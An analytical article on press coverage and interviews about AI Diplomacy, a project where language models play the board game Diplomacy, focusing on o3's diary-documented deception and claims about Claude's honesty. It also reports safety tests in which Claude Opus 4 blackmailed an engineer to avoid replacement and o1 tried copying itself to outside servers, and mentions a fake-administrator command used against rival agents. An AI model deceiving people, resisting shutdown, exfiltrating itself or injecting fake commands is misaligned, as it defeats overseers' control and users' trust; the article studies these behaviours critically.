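# Media coverage and interviews on Alex Duffy's AI Diplomacy

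## What AI Diplomacy was and what Every published about it

AI Diplomacy is a version of the board game Diplomacy in which large language models play every side. Alex Duffy built it with the developer Tyler Marques and several collaborators. Every, a company that publishes newsletters, makes software and trains other firms' staff to use AI, released it on 5 June 2025. People could watch the games on Twitch and download the code. Most people who heard of the project heard that OpenAI's model o3 lied to the other players and won, while Anthropic's Claude would not lie and lost. That contrast came from Every's own launch texts, some of which stated it far more absolutely than others.

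### The game

Diplomacy is a game without dice in which seven players each run one of the great powers of 1901: Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The map has 34 supply centres, and the first power to hold 18 of them wins. Each power starts with three centres and three units (armies or fleets), except Russia, which starts with four centres and four units.

Every's launch page, *AI Diplomacy*, describes a game in which players first negotiate and then give orders. In the negotiation phase, each model may send up to five messages, privately to one player or publicly to all. In the order phase, every power writes its orders in secret, and all orders take effect at once. A unit can hold its place, move to a neighbouring province, or support another unit's hold in or move to a neighbouring province. A fleet can also carry an army across water. Each unit has a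 strength of 1, and each valid support adds 1. The stronger side takes the province, and a tie leaves the defender in place.

One army attacking another fails because the strengths are equal, 1 against 1. If a neighbour's army supports the attack, it succeeds, 2 against 1. Players therefore need each other's help almost from the start, but the rules don't require them to give the support they promise.

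In a game from 17 May 2025, before the launch, o3 took a supply centre by making a false promise that influenced its opponent's orders. *Diplomacy Game Analysis* (2025), a commentary in the project's code repository that a language model apparently wrote, describes the game. By autumn 1914 o3, playing Germany, had repeatedly promised Russia (xAI's Grok 3) that it would support the Russian army's move from Warsaw to Ukraine and keep its own army in Silesia still. It then sent the Silesian army into Warsaw with support from Prussia, which gave the attack a strength of 2. An army ordered to leave a province cannot receive support for staying there, so a Russian army that tried to leave and failed would have defended Warsaw with a strength of 1. Germany took the supply centre and Russia lost the army. If Russia had distrusted the promise and kept its army in Warsaw with support from one neighbouring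 unit, the strengths would have been equal and the attack would have failed.

### Where the project came from

The idea grew out of an exchange on X. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, proposed testing language models by having them play games against each other. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, suggested Diplomacy. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, who owns X and founded xAI, replied. Brown had worked on Cicero, a Meta system that reached human level at Diplomacy in 2022. Cicero combined a small language model with a planning program and learned from records of human games. The proposal on X was for ordinary chatbots to play without such preparation.

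Duffy, then head of AI training at Every, wrote a basic version over a free weekend, according to Summify's *Launching AI Diplomacy*, a machine-made summary of a podcast interview with him. As Duffy recounts in *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work* (2025), the early software gave the models tables of every territory, unit and possible move, and the tables grew longer each turn. Games froze, and the models gave random orders, many of them illegal. Sam Paech, an AI researcher who had joined the project, then asked Duffy and Marques whether they could play the game from that information themselves. They could not, so the team rewrote the input as plain prose about who held what, which territories touched and which moves mattered that turn. Marques turned Duffy's first attempts at a display into the three-dimensional map that viewers saw.

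The repair affects how to interpret the results, because a model's play in AI Diplomacy depends partly on the harness, the software that describes the board to the model and passes its orders to the game. The same models blundered at random when given one description of the map but could scheme when given another.

### Diaries and relationship scores

Every listed 18 models on the launch page, although it wrote "a dozen AIs" at the top. Four came from OpenAI, three each from Anthropic and Google, two each from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, and one each from xAI, Meta, Mistral and Nous Research. Seven models played at a time.

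Besides messages and orders, the harness stored each player's scores for the other powers and a private diary. The scores ran from -2 for an enemy to 2 for an ally, and the model could revise them each turn. In the diary, which the audience could see but the other players could not, the model recorded its goals and reflected on past moves and negotiations. One screenshot Duffy published shows the diaries and scores of o3, playing Italy, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing France, while each planned to betray the other.

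The diary makes it possible to say that a model lied. Messages and orders alone show only that a model promised one thing and did another, which could be deceit, a change of mind or a mistake. A diary entry written between the promise and the order can help distinguish them. If a model tells Germany that its border is safe and then writes that it means to attack Germany, the message was a lie. If the model writes that it intends to help and its order then fails because it was illegal, the model made a mistake.

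The published prompts call for this directly. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025), a later research paper, describes a version in which each model must summarise the talks, state the moves it has agreed to and add "whether you intend to fulfil them". This produces clear evidence of intent, but it also presents every model with the option of breaking an agreement every turn, including a model that might never have raised it. A diary entry is also text that a model wrote on request, so it is good evidence of a plan but does not directly show the process that chose the orders.

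### The article of 5 June 2025

Duffy's launch article was titled "We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy. Here's Who Won." According to its subtitle, the models that did best had learned to lie, deceive and betray. In the opening, which is free to read, Duffy describes o3 scheming and manipulating other models, and Claude "often" choosing peace over victory. He starts with a message from DeepSeek's model R1, "Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight," and remarks that the model had chosen aggression "unprompted".

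Nobody told R1 to threaten a fleet, but the standard instructions that Duffy and colleagues later published give each power the goal of "world domination" and advise it to "expand aggressively". If the June games used similar wording, the instructions already called for aggression and R1 added the theatrical style.

The account of how each model played is for subscribers only, and several of its best-known details reach other readers through the press. The fullest retelling is Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy?* (2025), from the Indian news site. It calls o3 "ChatGPT 3.0" throughout, a slip that suggests a reporter new to the subject, but its main points fit what Every published openly. According to Firstpost, Duffy based his observations on 15 runs of the game:

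- o3 was the clear overall winner, through manipulation and deceit.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's strongest entrant, also won, by building alliances and then outmanoeuvring its opponents at speed.
- DeepSeek R1 came close to winning more than once. Tech Newsday's *Artificial Intellience Models Play Global Conflict and Diplomacy* (2025) adds that it did so at a far lower running cost than o3.
- Llama 4 Maverick, from Meta, was surprisingly good at making allies and planning betrayals.
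- Claude preferred peace to victory and sought cooperation.

Most of the evidence against o3 comes from two episodes. In one, o3 wrote in its diary that it had deliberately misled Germany, which Gemini 2.5 Pro was playing, and that it was ready to "exploit German collapse". Duffy built the diary to reveal this kind of intent, and the entry rules out bad luck or a botched order as the explanation.

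In the other episode, Claude began the game as an ally of Gemini 2.5 Pro. o3 persuaded it to change sides with the prospect of a four-way draw, then betrayed it, eliminated it and won the game. Human players of Diplomacy do agree to draws, so a model trained on text about the ordinary game had some reason to treat the offer as real. But the launch page mentions only one way to win, holding 18 centres, and the prompts in the later paper include the words "nothing else will do" about that target. Firstpost does not give a diary entry from the moment of the offer, so a reader cannot tell whether o3 was lying when it proposed the draw or decided to betray Claude afterwards.

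*Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?*, an Every newsletter that followed the launch, describes events that may come from the same game. When Gemini 2.5 Pro looked likely to win as Germany, o3 led a coalition to stop it while secretly protecting Germany from elimination, then turned at the end and won. The newsletter also reports that o3, playing Italy, maintained different false stories for different players across more than 40 game years. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, playing England, wrote 300-word diplomatic messages and was eliminated early.

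The sample size is unclear. Every's newsletter mentions "dozens of games" lasting up to 36 hours each, while the article reports 15 runs; the larger figure may include trials. Fifteen games have 105 seats, which would give each of 18 models fewer than six games on average. With so few games, the country a model was assigned and the neighbours it faced could matter as much as its own tendencies.

### How firmly Every put the claim about Claude

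Every and its collaborators described Claude's honesty in at least four places, some more strongly than others. Duffy's article says Claude "often" opted for peace. Marques's launch post on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, is hedged in much the same way. The post, which survives on the mirror site frontpage, says Claude "often refuses to lie", whereas o3 "has no problem with lying". The newsletter drops the "often" and says the Claude models couldn't give up their collaborative instincts even when survival required deception. The strongest claim appears on the *AI Diplomacy* page of Product Hunt, a site where companies show off new products. The launch notice there says Claude 4 Opus "refused to betray anyone", even when losing.

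The May game fits the hedged versions better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model than Opus, played Italy. In spring 1902 it repeatedly reassured Austria that their pact over Trieste and Venice still held, then attacked from Venice and took Trieste. *Diplomacy Game Analysis* reasonably classes this as a betrayal. It contradicts any general statement that Claude models would not deceive, though not the claim about Opus.

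The same commentary makes a less convincing charge. It gives its top betrayal score to Claude's conduct in autumn 1908, when Claude, playing Italy, promised o3's Germany that an army in Rumania would support an attack from Galicia on Warsaw, then ordered that army to hold. According to the commentary, Germany needed the support to attack with 3 against 2, and the attack failed without it. But Rumania does not border Warsaw on the Diplomacy map, and a unit can support an attack only on a province it could enter, so Claude had promised something impossible. Perhaps Claude realised this when writing its orders, or perhaps it never meant to help. Either way, Germany could not have had the support, and o3, which was counting on it, had not noticed either. A count of broken promises in these games will include some that could not have been kept.

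### Benchmarks as memes

Duffy wanted AI Diplomacy to become a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. In the free part of the article, he argues that most existing benchmarks are no longer useful for telling models apart because models now routinely ace them. He cites the AI company Hugging Face, which had recently taken down its popular leaderboard of language models.

Duffy argues more broadly that "benchmarks are memes", ideas that spread because people find them interesting and copy them. For example, the programmer Simon Willison began asking models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, others took up the joke, and Google eventually mentioned it in the keynote at its annual conference. A benchmark's popularity then affects how models are trained. If a model succeeds at a task one time in ten, its developer can train the next model on those successes until it succeeds nine times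 in ten. On this view, whoever invents a catchy test has some influence over what AI companies build, and a game that Duffy's barber could enjoy is more likely to catch on than an exam.

The argument fits poorly with the game he chose. Duffy writes that he wanted to learn which models were trustworthy and which would win under pressure, but those qualities conflict in Diplomacy, and the article's subtitle favours the liars. If developers do train towards whatever a popular test rewards, ranking models by Diplomacy wins would encourage deceit, while ranking them by kept promises would discourage it. The later paper does measure promises.

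The subscriber-only part of the article also lists five qualities of a successful benchmark. Duffy and colleagues later published five merits of Diplomacy as a test, which give a fair idea of what Duffy values in a benchmark. Players must adapt to one another, use persuasion as well as tactics, and keep a coherent strategy over many turns. Memorised answers don't help, and clear rules about winning make the outcome easy to score.

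Every had a commercial interest in AI Diplomacy. It employed Duffy, who built the project, and published the findings. It also sold AI training, which Duffy led. Every advertises its consulting arm in the launch article, warning that a company is "already behind" unless at least 90 per cent of its team uses AI every day. Duffy opens the article by asking whether to trust AI, and a reader with that question was also a possible customer. This does not make the games false, and anyone can use the open code to run more of them. But Every chose which episodes to tell. The launch page, the newsletter and the Product Hunt notice describe threats, diaries and betrayals, and none has a table of which models played in each game and who won.

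## How the press and social media retold the games

The company Every presented the games as a contest between o3 and Claude before anyone outside the company wrote about them. On its launch page, it asked whether o3 would "stab Claude in the back and seize victory", and it asked nearly the same question on Product Hunt. Eighteen models took part, so it could have chosen many other pairs. Most writers who covered the story in June 2025 kept this pairing, but they disagreed about what Claude had done and how many games the claim was based on.

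### Where the wording came from

The starkest versions of the contrast between manipulative and peaceful models come from text that Every wrote to attract clicks. Brandon Gell of Every apparently posted the Product Hunt notice, since the replies congratulate him by name. The notice lists the contrast among the team's "favorite insights": o3 had become a "master manipulator" and Claude 4 Opus had refused to betray anyone. The subtitle of Duffy's article credits the best models with learning to lie but omits Claude. Every's weekend newsletter includes both sides in a short plug for the article: "Some models were master manipulators, others true pacifists."

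"o3 lies, Claude can't" seems to condense several similar sentences and to have no single author. Searches of X posts by Duffy and by Dan Shipper, Every's co-founder and chief executive, found no earlier use of the phrase. The nearest first-hand wording is Marques's "often refuses to lie", in the Hacker News post that frontpage preserves.

The condensed version also hides a disagreement. Gell and Marques write that Claude refused to lie, while the newsletter describes the Claude models as unable to, because they "couldn't abandon their collaborative instincts". If a model refused, its private diary should show it considering a profitable lie and rejecting it. A model that couldn't lie would either never think of it or try and fail. Every's free texts include no diary entry by Claude that would settle which happened. The newsletter's description is wrong for at least one Claude model, because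 Claude 3.7 Sonnet betrayed Austria in the May game.

### How "master of deception" travelled

Wes Roth, who makes YouTube videos about AI news, reviewed the project within days of the launch, and Every's newsletter directed readers to his review. His own newsletter, Natural 20, also covered the story in *OpenAI o3 Dominates Deception Diplomacy*. It has an item headed "OpenAI's o3 is a 'MASTER OF DECEPTION' Researchers Stunned", which is apparently the video's title, but the item doesn't name any researcher who was stunned. Every's newsletter says the team was "astounded" by the behaviour of the models in general. In Duffy's article, his eyes widened at R1's threat about the Black Sea fleet, which didn't involve o3.

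In the summary, Roth credits o3 with secret coalitions and Gemini with strategy, and adds that Claude "struggles with deceit". A reader who knew only this version would conclude that Claude had tried to lie and done it badly, when it had refused to lie.

The phrase "master of deception" does not appear in the free parts of Every's texts, which use "master manipulator". Duffy may have used it in the part for subscribers, or Roth may have coined it. It next appeared in India, where Gadgets 360, the technology site of the broadcaster NDTV, attributed it to an AI researcher. The headline of the site's *OpenAI’s o3 Outsmarts Rivals in AI Strategy Battle* (2025) includes "Called 'A Master of Deception' by AI Researcher". The site also used a plainer headline, which the news aggregator Ground News lists under 13 June as *This AI Researcher Pitted AI Models Against Each Other* (2025). Ground News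 credits Gadgets 360 with breaking the news that day, although Tech Newsday had run the story six days earlier.

Gadgets 360's summary contradicts the popular framing. Gadgets 360 lists Claude Opus 4 among the players and writes that each model "resorted to lies, deceit, and betrayal" to try to win, but Gell had written that Claude Opus 4 betrayed nobody, even when losing. Gadgets 360 most likely paraphrased Duffy's subtitle carelessly. The subtitle has the same three ideas in the same order but applies them only to "the models that did the best".

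The next retelling, Chougule's *OpenAI's o3 Model Outsmarts Rivals* on the Indian news site The Bridge Chronicle, doesn't mention Diplomacy, Every or Duffy. Its headline is so close to Gadgets 360's that Gadgets 360 was probably the source. Chougule credits the label to "leading AI researchers" and places the deception in unspecified "simulated environments". The article lists the label among o3's selling points, along with fewer major errors than its predecessor, a long memory for text, and high scores in programming contests. Unlike the more sensational reports, it describes the behavior as game-playing skill rather than deception "in the malicious sense". That is a fair point about Diplomacy, where all the players know that the others may lie, but readers can't see why it is fair because the article leaves out the game.

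### What the news reports added

Tech Newsday published Jim Love's article, "Artificial Intellience [sic] Models Play Global Conflict and Diplomacy: What We Can Learn", on 7 June. Love refers to "a project" on Twitch and GitHub but never names Every or Duffy, so readers can't tell whose findings he is reporting. He writes that the benchmark "is praised" but doesn't say by whom. His descriptions of the models match Every's, and like Roth, he says o3 formed "secret coalitions". He ends by referring readers to a YouTube overview, so he may have relied on a video as much as on Every's article.

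Love adds that o3's deceit raises questions about how such models would behave where safety matters, and that Claude's losses suggest honesty "reduces competitiveness" in adversarial settings. The second inference goes well beyond what the games show, because o3 and Claude differ in much more than how readily they lie. One may plan further ahead, read the map better or write fewer illegal orders. By Every's account, Gemini 2.5 Pro won mainly through alliances and fast manoeuvre. Llama 4 Maverick planned good betrayals, but the reports mention no win for it. Every described no test that isolates the effect of honesty. Such a test would require running the same model in the same seat many times, telling it to keep its promises in half the games and leaving it free to break them in the rest.

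Love also writes that the "randomized" nature of the scenarios stops models from relying on memory, which is only partly right. A memorised script is less useful in Diplomacy because the other players' moves vary, but the game has no random element after the players have their countries, and it always opens from the same position.

Firstpost followed on 10 June with a report headlined as ChatGPT winning "a battle for world domination through lies, deception". The report attributes remarks to Duffy throughout, but the traceable ones come from his article, and nothing in it suggests that Firstpost interviewed him. Its additions were mostly alarmist. The opening describes AI outlining "world domination", which sounds like the models' own ambition but was the goal set by the game. A subheading describes a rude message R1 sent during the game as "outright violence".

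Firstpost also compared R1 to China's "wolf warrior" diplomats, a nickname for officials who take a combative tone with other countries. The comparison attributes R1's manner to the nationality of the company that made it. But Every's newsletter reported that R1 had a habit of "changing personality based on which country it played", which suggests that its manner depended at least partly on its position in the game.

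*A Programmer Had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Other AI Models Play*, by Lacort and Alfaro, presents a similar idea. The rest of its headline says that each model "Developed a Unique Personality". The article appeared in Xataka On, the English-language sister of a Spanish technology site, and follows Every's promotion almost line by line. It repeats the Product Hunt claim that Claude 4 Opus refuses to betray others, and the newsletter's claim that it does so even when this guarantees defeat. The article doesn't mention who won, and it gets some details wrong. Every had written that games lasted up to 36 hours, but Lacort and Alfaro call Diplomacy "a 36-hour strategy board game". Every also wrote that o3 maintained its false stories for more than 40 game years. Lacort and Alfaro write 40 turns, which is at most half as long because a year of Diplomacy has a spring and an autumn turn.

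They then attribute each model's personality to its maker. In their account, Claude's comes from Anthropic's safety principles, o3's from the "ruthless efficiency" of Silicon Valley, and R1's theatrical streak from "specific cultures". Neither they nor Love nor Firstpost quotes an outside expert, who might have asked how to tell a company's values from the effects of the prompt and the model's position on the map.

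The texts from Every and the reports that followed differ on two points that readers need to know to judge the framing.

| Text | Number of games | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Duffy's article, as Firstpost relays it | 15 | Preferred peace to victory |
| Every's newsletter | "Dozens" | Could not stop cooperating |
| Product Hunt notice | "Countless" | Refused to betray anyone (Opus) |
| Natural 20 | Not given | Struggled with deceit |
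| Tech Newsday | Not given | Avoided lying, and others exploited it |
| Gadgets 360, in its summary | Not given | Lied, like every other model |
| Lacort and Alfaro | "Dozens" | Refused to betray others (Opus) |

The three figures in the first column began with Every, which used them all within a few days. "Countless" is sales talk, and nobody who reported the story seems to have asked how the other two fit together. None of these texts gives the number of games that o3 won, which the headlines depend on.

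### Is it betrayal if a model was trained to do it?

After describing the models as if they had personalities, Lacort and Alfaro argue that an AI has no hidden agenda and only reflects ours. They call the experiment a "technological Rorschach test", after the inkblots in which people see what is on their own minds. "We interpret betrayal where there's only parameter optimization", they write, and loyalty where there are only constraints from training.

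Lacort and Alfaro are right that o3's behaviour in the games came from OpenAI's training and the harness's instructions. But explaining where the behaviour came from doesn't show that it wasn't betrayal. A salesman whose employer taught him to mislead customers still misleads them. To show that "betrayal" is only the reader's projection, they would need to show that the word adds nothing to saying that o3's promises and orders happened not to match.

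The private diaries are the best evidence that o3 deceived Germany. o3 had a hidden agenda in a fairly literal sense, because the harness stored its diary entry about misleading Germany, kept it from Germany, and let o3 draw on it in later turns. Someone reading the diary could have predicted that o3 would turn on Germany, while someone reading only its messages would have predicted the opposite. People ordinarily call that kind of difference deceit, whether or not the model experienced anything.

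The objection is stronger when applied to the diaries themselves. Duffy says the team added them after asking what a human player would keep in mind, and a model trained on human writing can imitate a schemer's notebook. That weakens any claim about what o3 would do without being asked, but the message to Germany was still dishonest.

Lacort and Alfaro have the stronger case on loyalty. A player's orders can show that it broke a promise, and its diary can show that it meant to, but a kept promise has several possible explanations. Claude may have considered a betrayal and rejected it, failed to notice the opportunity, or judged the attack too risky. Calling all of these pacifism is the kind of projection the two writers had in mind, and their own phrase "self-destructive pacifist" is an example of it.

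The Daily AI Show, a podcast, discussed the same problem on 26 June in a 55-minute episode called "AI Diplomacy: What LLM Do You Trust?". The show lists four co-hosts, Andy Halliday, Beth Lyons, Brian Maucere and Karl Yeh, and no guest. According to the episode notes, they spent nearly five minutes on the diaries. They then spent about two minutes on what "intent to deceive" could mean for a language model, though the notes include no answer, and moved on to values and human-like reasoning. It made sense to discuss the diaries first because they raise the question of intent.

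The retellings mistakenly call the diaries "post-game" in one place and "post-move" in another. The models in AI Diplomacy wrote their diaries during play. The timing matters because a model that explains its moves after the fact may be making up a reason, as people often do.

The notes contrast o3 and Claude about as sharply as any coverage in 2025. They call o3, which they label "GPT-4 (O3)", the "Machiavellian Prince" and Claude the "Principled Pacifist", a model that "acted ethically even if it meant losing". This treats lying in Diplomacy as a moral failing, even though deception is a normal part of the game. The hosts also cautioned, as the news reports did not, that one deceptive game doesn't prove that language models are inherently dangerous.

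### The other story about Claude

Other AI news that summer portrayed Claude very differently. On 23 May, two weeks before Every's launch, Fortune (2025) covered the release of Claude Opus 4 and the safety report that Anthropic published with it. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, had advised against deploying an early version, partly because of its capacity for scheming. The report also described a test in which the model used blackmail to avoid being replaced.

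The news agency AFP brought the blackmail to a general audience on 29 June with a report by Thomas Urbain, which Fortune ran as "AI is learning to lie, scheme, and threaten its creators during stress-testing scenarios". The report opens with Claude 4 threatening to expose an engineer's extramarital affair when it faced being unplugged. Its first paragraphs don't make clear that testers had invented the engineer and the affair. The report then describes OpenAI's older model o1 trying to copy itself to outside servers and denying it when caught.

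Unlike the writers on AI Diplomacy, Urbain spoke to people outside the companies. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, told him the deception was real and strategic, and distinct from ordinary mistakes. Michael Chen of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, said it was an open question whether more capable future models would tend towards honesty or deception. Urbain also reported that the behaviour had so far emerged only when researchers deliberately put models in extreme situations.

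The blackmail test doesn't refute Gell's claim that Opus betrayed nobody at Diplomacy, because blackmail over a real secret doesn't require a lie. A model could keep every promise to its allies in a board game and still threaten to reveal something true when a scenario threatens it with shutdown. But the test does undercut the broader conclusion many readers would draw from Gell's claim, that Claude is the model to trust.

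### How many people heard it

Duffy gives the only large audience figures, writing in his article of 25 June that 50,000 people watched live on Twitch and that "millions would see" the project around the world. Both figures describe a product of Every, which published the article, and Duffy doesn't explain how they were counted. The Twitch figure could be the number of people who opened the stream at any point or the number watching at once, which would be a far bigger success. The "millions" presumably include people who saw videos, articles and posts by others. If the total was at least two million, at most one person in forty watched live, and nearly everyone else learned what happened from a retelling.

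Counts from other sites are much smaller. The project's Product Hunt page shows 122 followers, and Marques's post on Hacker News had two points after eight months. These counts don't disprove Duffy's figures, because following a page takes more effort than glancing at a stream. They suggest that the story spread mainly through Roth, the news sites and Every's subscribers, rather than through forums where programmers might have looked at the code.

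The borrowed phrases show that Every's wording reached readers in several countries within about a week, but no survey measured whether the games changed people's opinions of o3 or Claude. The AFP report on lying AI models, which doesn't mention AI Diplomacy, also circulated in June 2025, so readers who came to believe that month that AI models deceive could have got the idea from either story or both.

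The few surviving public reactions from launch day are mostly about games. On Product Hunt, people congratulated the team, asked how the models would do against a human and wished for better computer opponents in Civilization. None of them discussed Claude's refusal to betray. On Hacker News, a regular user of Gemini, o3 and Claude replied to Marques: "I was rooting for Claude the entire time lol. I'm not sure why."

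## What Duffy said in interviews

In October 2025 Duffy said Claude lost because it kept pushing for a draw in games where its instructions ruled one out. This explanation doesn't fit the popular story well. He called the behavior sticking to its morals, but Claude may also have misread the rules.

Duffy gave at least four interviews about the project that year. The first came out on 11 June, six days after the launch, on *Latent Space*, swyx and Alessio's podcast for AI engineers. Its title has the lightning bolt that Latent Space uses for a series of shorter, YouTube-only episodes on breaking news. On 15 October Dan Shipper interviewed him for Every's podcast, *AI & I*, whose listeners mostly want to use AI at work. Every published the full transcript as *We Taught AI to Play Games*. The YouTubers Wes Roth and Dylan Curious followed on 23 October with an interview for viewers of AI news.

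The last of the four interviews reached people who play Diplomacy as a hobby. Gavin and Ken, the hosts of Diplomacy Games, talked to Duffy for about an hour in *Interview with Alex Duffy* (2025), released on 21 November. Their show notes list five minutes on the models' styles of play and eight on strategy and how models might learn from earlier games, but don't include his answers.

Shipper pressed Duffy harder on trust than anyone covering AI Diplomacy had in June, even though he was Duffy's boss and Every had invested in the company Duffy was launching that day.

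### Why Claude lost

Shipper told Duffy he loved that Claude "kept losing because it was too honest". Duffy agreed and called it "so sweet", but then gave a different reason. He said Claude hadn't won a single game, "not because it didn't want to", but because it kept pushing for a draw, which its instructions explicitly ruled out.

Honesty makes winning harder but not impossible, since an honest player can still attack a neighbour to whom it has promised nothing. A player who wants a draw will stop short of the 18 supply centres needed to win, however well it lies. A model that proposes a draw after reading that draws are impossible may simply have been following the rules of the ordinary game, which allows them, and nothing Duffy told Shipper rules this out.

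Just before the launch, Duffy had described Claude differently. In his talk *Benchmarks Are Memes* at the AI Engineer World's Fair in San Francisco, he called the Claude models "naively optimistic" and said that models like o3 took advantage of them. His main example was the game in which o3 won Claude Opus over by offering a four-way draw. He added that Gemini 2.5 Pro had quickly reached 16 centres with Opus's support and at one point came within one centre of victory, and that Opus called o3 out when o3 tried to take the lead.

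Duffy showed the audience a statement Opus wrote at the time, saying that coalition unity had prevailed and the players had agreed to the four-way draw. Opus apparently believed the offer and so was deceived, but this doesn't show whether it would deceive anyone itself.

Gemini 2.5 Flash shows that a model can be willing to deceive and still be easy to fool. Duffy said that when o3 betrayed Flash at the end of a game, Flash attributed the attack to a miscommunication or a typo. Yet one of the screenshots he published at the launch shows Flash planning a betrayal of its own.

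If every model in that game was told that a draw was impossible, o3 offered a draw that its own instructions ruled out. It either lied or, like Opus, overlooked that line. Lying seems more likely, given what o3 wrote in its diary about misleading Germany.

The account closest to "Claude can't lie" comes from the *Latent Space* interview. According to Summify's machine-generated summary, Duffy described Claude as too polite for the deception the game requires. The summary also describes Claude as "too nice" and often agreeing to draws, so the two explanations appear together even there.

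There is some evidence that Opus really did treat other players differently. *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena*, which Duffy published in Every in August 2025, compares the models' relationship scores with the number of centres they held. As they grew stronger, all the models except Claude Opus 4 rated more of the other powers as enemies. A player that still rates its neighbours as friends when it is strong enough to conquer them will find a draw attractive, whether or not it objects to lying.

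Claude's failure to win a single game is weaker evidence of a handicap than it sounds. Three of the 18 launch models were Claude models. If they filled a sixth of the seats in the 15 runs that Firstpost reported, and every player had an equal chance of winning, they had about a one in fifteen chance of winning no games. That is unlikely enough to be interesting, but it doesn't prove that Claude had a handicap or show what the handicap might be.

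### Who schemed

When asked what the games had shown, Duffy named o3 and Llama 4 among "the biggest schemers". He used the term for models that promised to back another player and then betrayed it, having written in their diaries "ahead of time" that they would.

In the talk, Duffy said o3 was "one of the only ones" to promise support and then gloat in its diary that the other player had fallen for it. If so, most of the 18 models rarely or never did this. Claude was therefore not unusual for not scheming, although the popular comparison with o3 makes it look that way.

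Duffy attributed o3's success to more than lying. He told Shipper that o3 built coalitions and noticed when another power was becoming too strong, then weakened it. Any good Diplomacy player needs to watch the balance of power, which doesn't require dishonesty. In the talk, Duffy added that o3 looked for weak models to use as pawns. He described Gemini 2.5 Pro, the other model he named as a winner, as "just great at executing".

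### Prompts, and a mistake about Opus

Shipper then asked how newer models had done. Duffy said o3 still led overall, but the prompt "makes a huge difference". His team had written aggressive prompts and tuned them by running models many times against weaker opponents. GPT-5, which the team had tested with OpenAI before its release, gained more from these prompts than any other model. It ranked very low with minimal reasoning and the basic prompt, but "jumped all the way up" with the tuned prompt. Claude 4 did well with both the basic and tuned prompts.

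Shipper had introduced the question by saying that the launch came before Opus 4, "I believe", and Duffy didn't correct him. But Every had named Claude 4 Opus in its launch notice on Product Hunt. The mistake makes it sound as if an old Claude lost through honesty and a new one learned to compete. The "Claude 4" that Duffy praised seems to have been a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that can take in a million tokens (pieces of text) at once, and Sonnet 4 belongs to the same generation as Opus 4.

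The tests also differed. In August, Every had reported that Sonnet 4 performed best with the basic prompt, in games where each tested model played France against weaker opponents. Sonnet may be better at the game than Opus. But a trusting model should also do better when no opponent schemes as well as o3, so the result is compatible with Duffy's first description of Claude as naive.

Duffy's remarks on prompts are in tension with his claim that the models had "very distinct personalities". He told Shipper that anyone building such a game faces three "infinite problem spaces": how to describe the board to the model, which tools to give it (such as the diary), and how to word the prompt. Nobody can find the best combination, which may differ from model to model, so the builder has to rely on intuition. A ranking from one set-up therefore partly reflects how well that set-up suited each model.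 AI Engineer's *Alex Duffy*, a profile on the conference's site, states this more firmly than he did, describing the results as reflecting "particular game conditions, not fixed model personalities".

Shipper suggested a fairer contest, in which an expert prompter gets the best out of each model. Duffy was planning a similar tournament called Battle of the Bots, in which each entrant writes a prompt, locks it in, and leaves an agent to play. He expected Diplomacy champions, International Math Olympiad winners and YouTube creators to take part. He wondered whether the winner would be a Diplomacy expert, a skilled prompter, or a "jailbreaker" whose agent sends rivals a fake administrator command telling them to treat it as an ally.

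The tournament could have shown whether a good prompt gets Claude to lie and win. If one did, it would disprove the claim that Claude "can't". But the tournament was repeatedly delayed. In August Every announced it for September, with a $1,000 prize. In mid-October Duffy was still inviting applications, and in late November Diplomacy Games was still sending listeners to a page to register their interest.

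### If the game rewards lying

Shipper pointed out that models are supposed to lie in Diplomacy, and asked how a company should use the game to judge whether a model is trustworthy where it shouldn't lie.

Duffy answered that it depends on what the company wants. If the company wants a model that never lies, it can change the rules to tell the model not to lie, add a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) to check that the model's orders follow its messages "to the letter", and then train the model on games that reward telling the truth. If it wants a model that succeeds "above all else", it can reward deception instead.

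Shipper had asked about judging, and this answer is mostly about training, but it does contain a useful idea. Under the ordinary rules, a lie by o3 is weak evidence that it would lie to a customer. If the instructions forbid lying and a model lies anyway, it has disobeyed them, which a customer would want to know.

The proposed check compares messages with orders, so it can catch a model that promises support and then attacks, but it would miss a good deal of other deception. It would have trouble with o3's offer of a four-way draw, the best-known deception of the launch games, because no order in Diplomacy ends the game in a draw, which leaves nothing to compare the offer with. A model could also lie about what a third player had told it, or learn to make promises too vague for its orders to contradict.

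Shipper then asked how a model trained not to lie in one particular game would behave in other situations.

Duffy began with the diaries. He had been listening to Anthropic researchers discuss the need to rely on what a model writes in its chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before an answer. The concern also applies to AI Diplomacy, since a model that kept its plans out of its diary would look more honest than it was, but Duffy said that was a separate conversation.

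Then he gave a reason to expect behaviour to carry over. As models get larger and train on more varied text, they seem to form one concept for a word such as "large" instead of storing it separately for each language. A model might likewise connect what it learns in Diplomacy with other work, especially if its prompt tells it to approach the game as, for example, a customer service agent would.

That makes transfer plausible but doesn't show that honesty transfers. If a shared concept allows truthfulness learned in the game to transfer to other settings, deceit can transfer the same way. Duffy had just said that any developer could choose to train a model for ruses, but neither man asked how such a model would behave with users.

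The evidence that Duffy and his colleagues cite concerns skill, which a model could gain without becoming more truthful. He told Shipper about a doctoral student at Rice University who found that vision models trained on games became better at mathematics than those trained on mathematics. The prompts had encouraged the models to treat the game Snake as a grid of coordinates. A later column, available on the listening app ElevenReader, argues that Diplomacy trains skills also needed in customer support, such as keeping track of context while requests change. AI Engineer mentions apparent gains in research on company filings from work with the railway-finance game 1830.

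Answering Shipper's question would require training one copy of a model to keep its promises in Diplomacy and another to break them when that gives it an advantage, then counting how often each misleads people outside the game. Duffy offered a hypothesis but no results from such an experiment.

### Less fear, and a company

Duffy hopes that watching the games makes people less afraid of AI. He told Shipper that "almost 50,000 unique viewers" had come to the Twitch stream over a week, many of them from gaming rather than AI. They could see models blunder or choose a plainly poor strategy, he said, "and it became less scary". He had noticed something similar among Every's consulting clients, where the heaviest users of AI tools were the least afraid of them because they knew where the tools went wrong.

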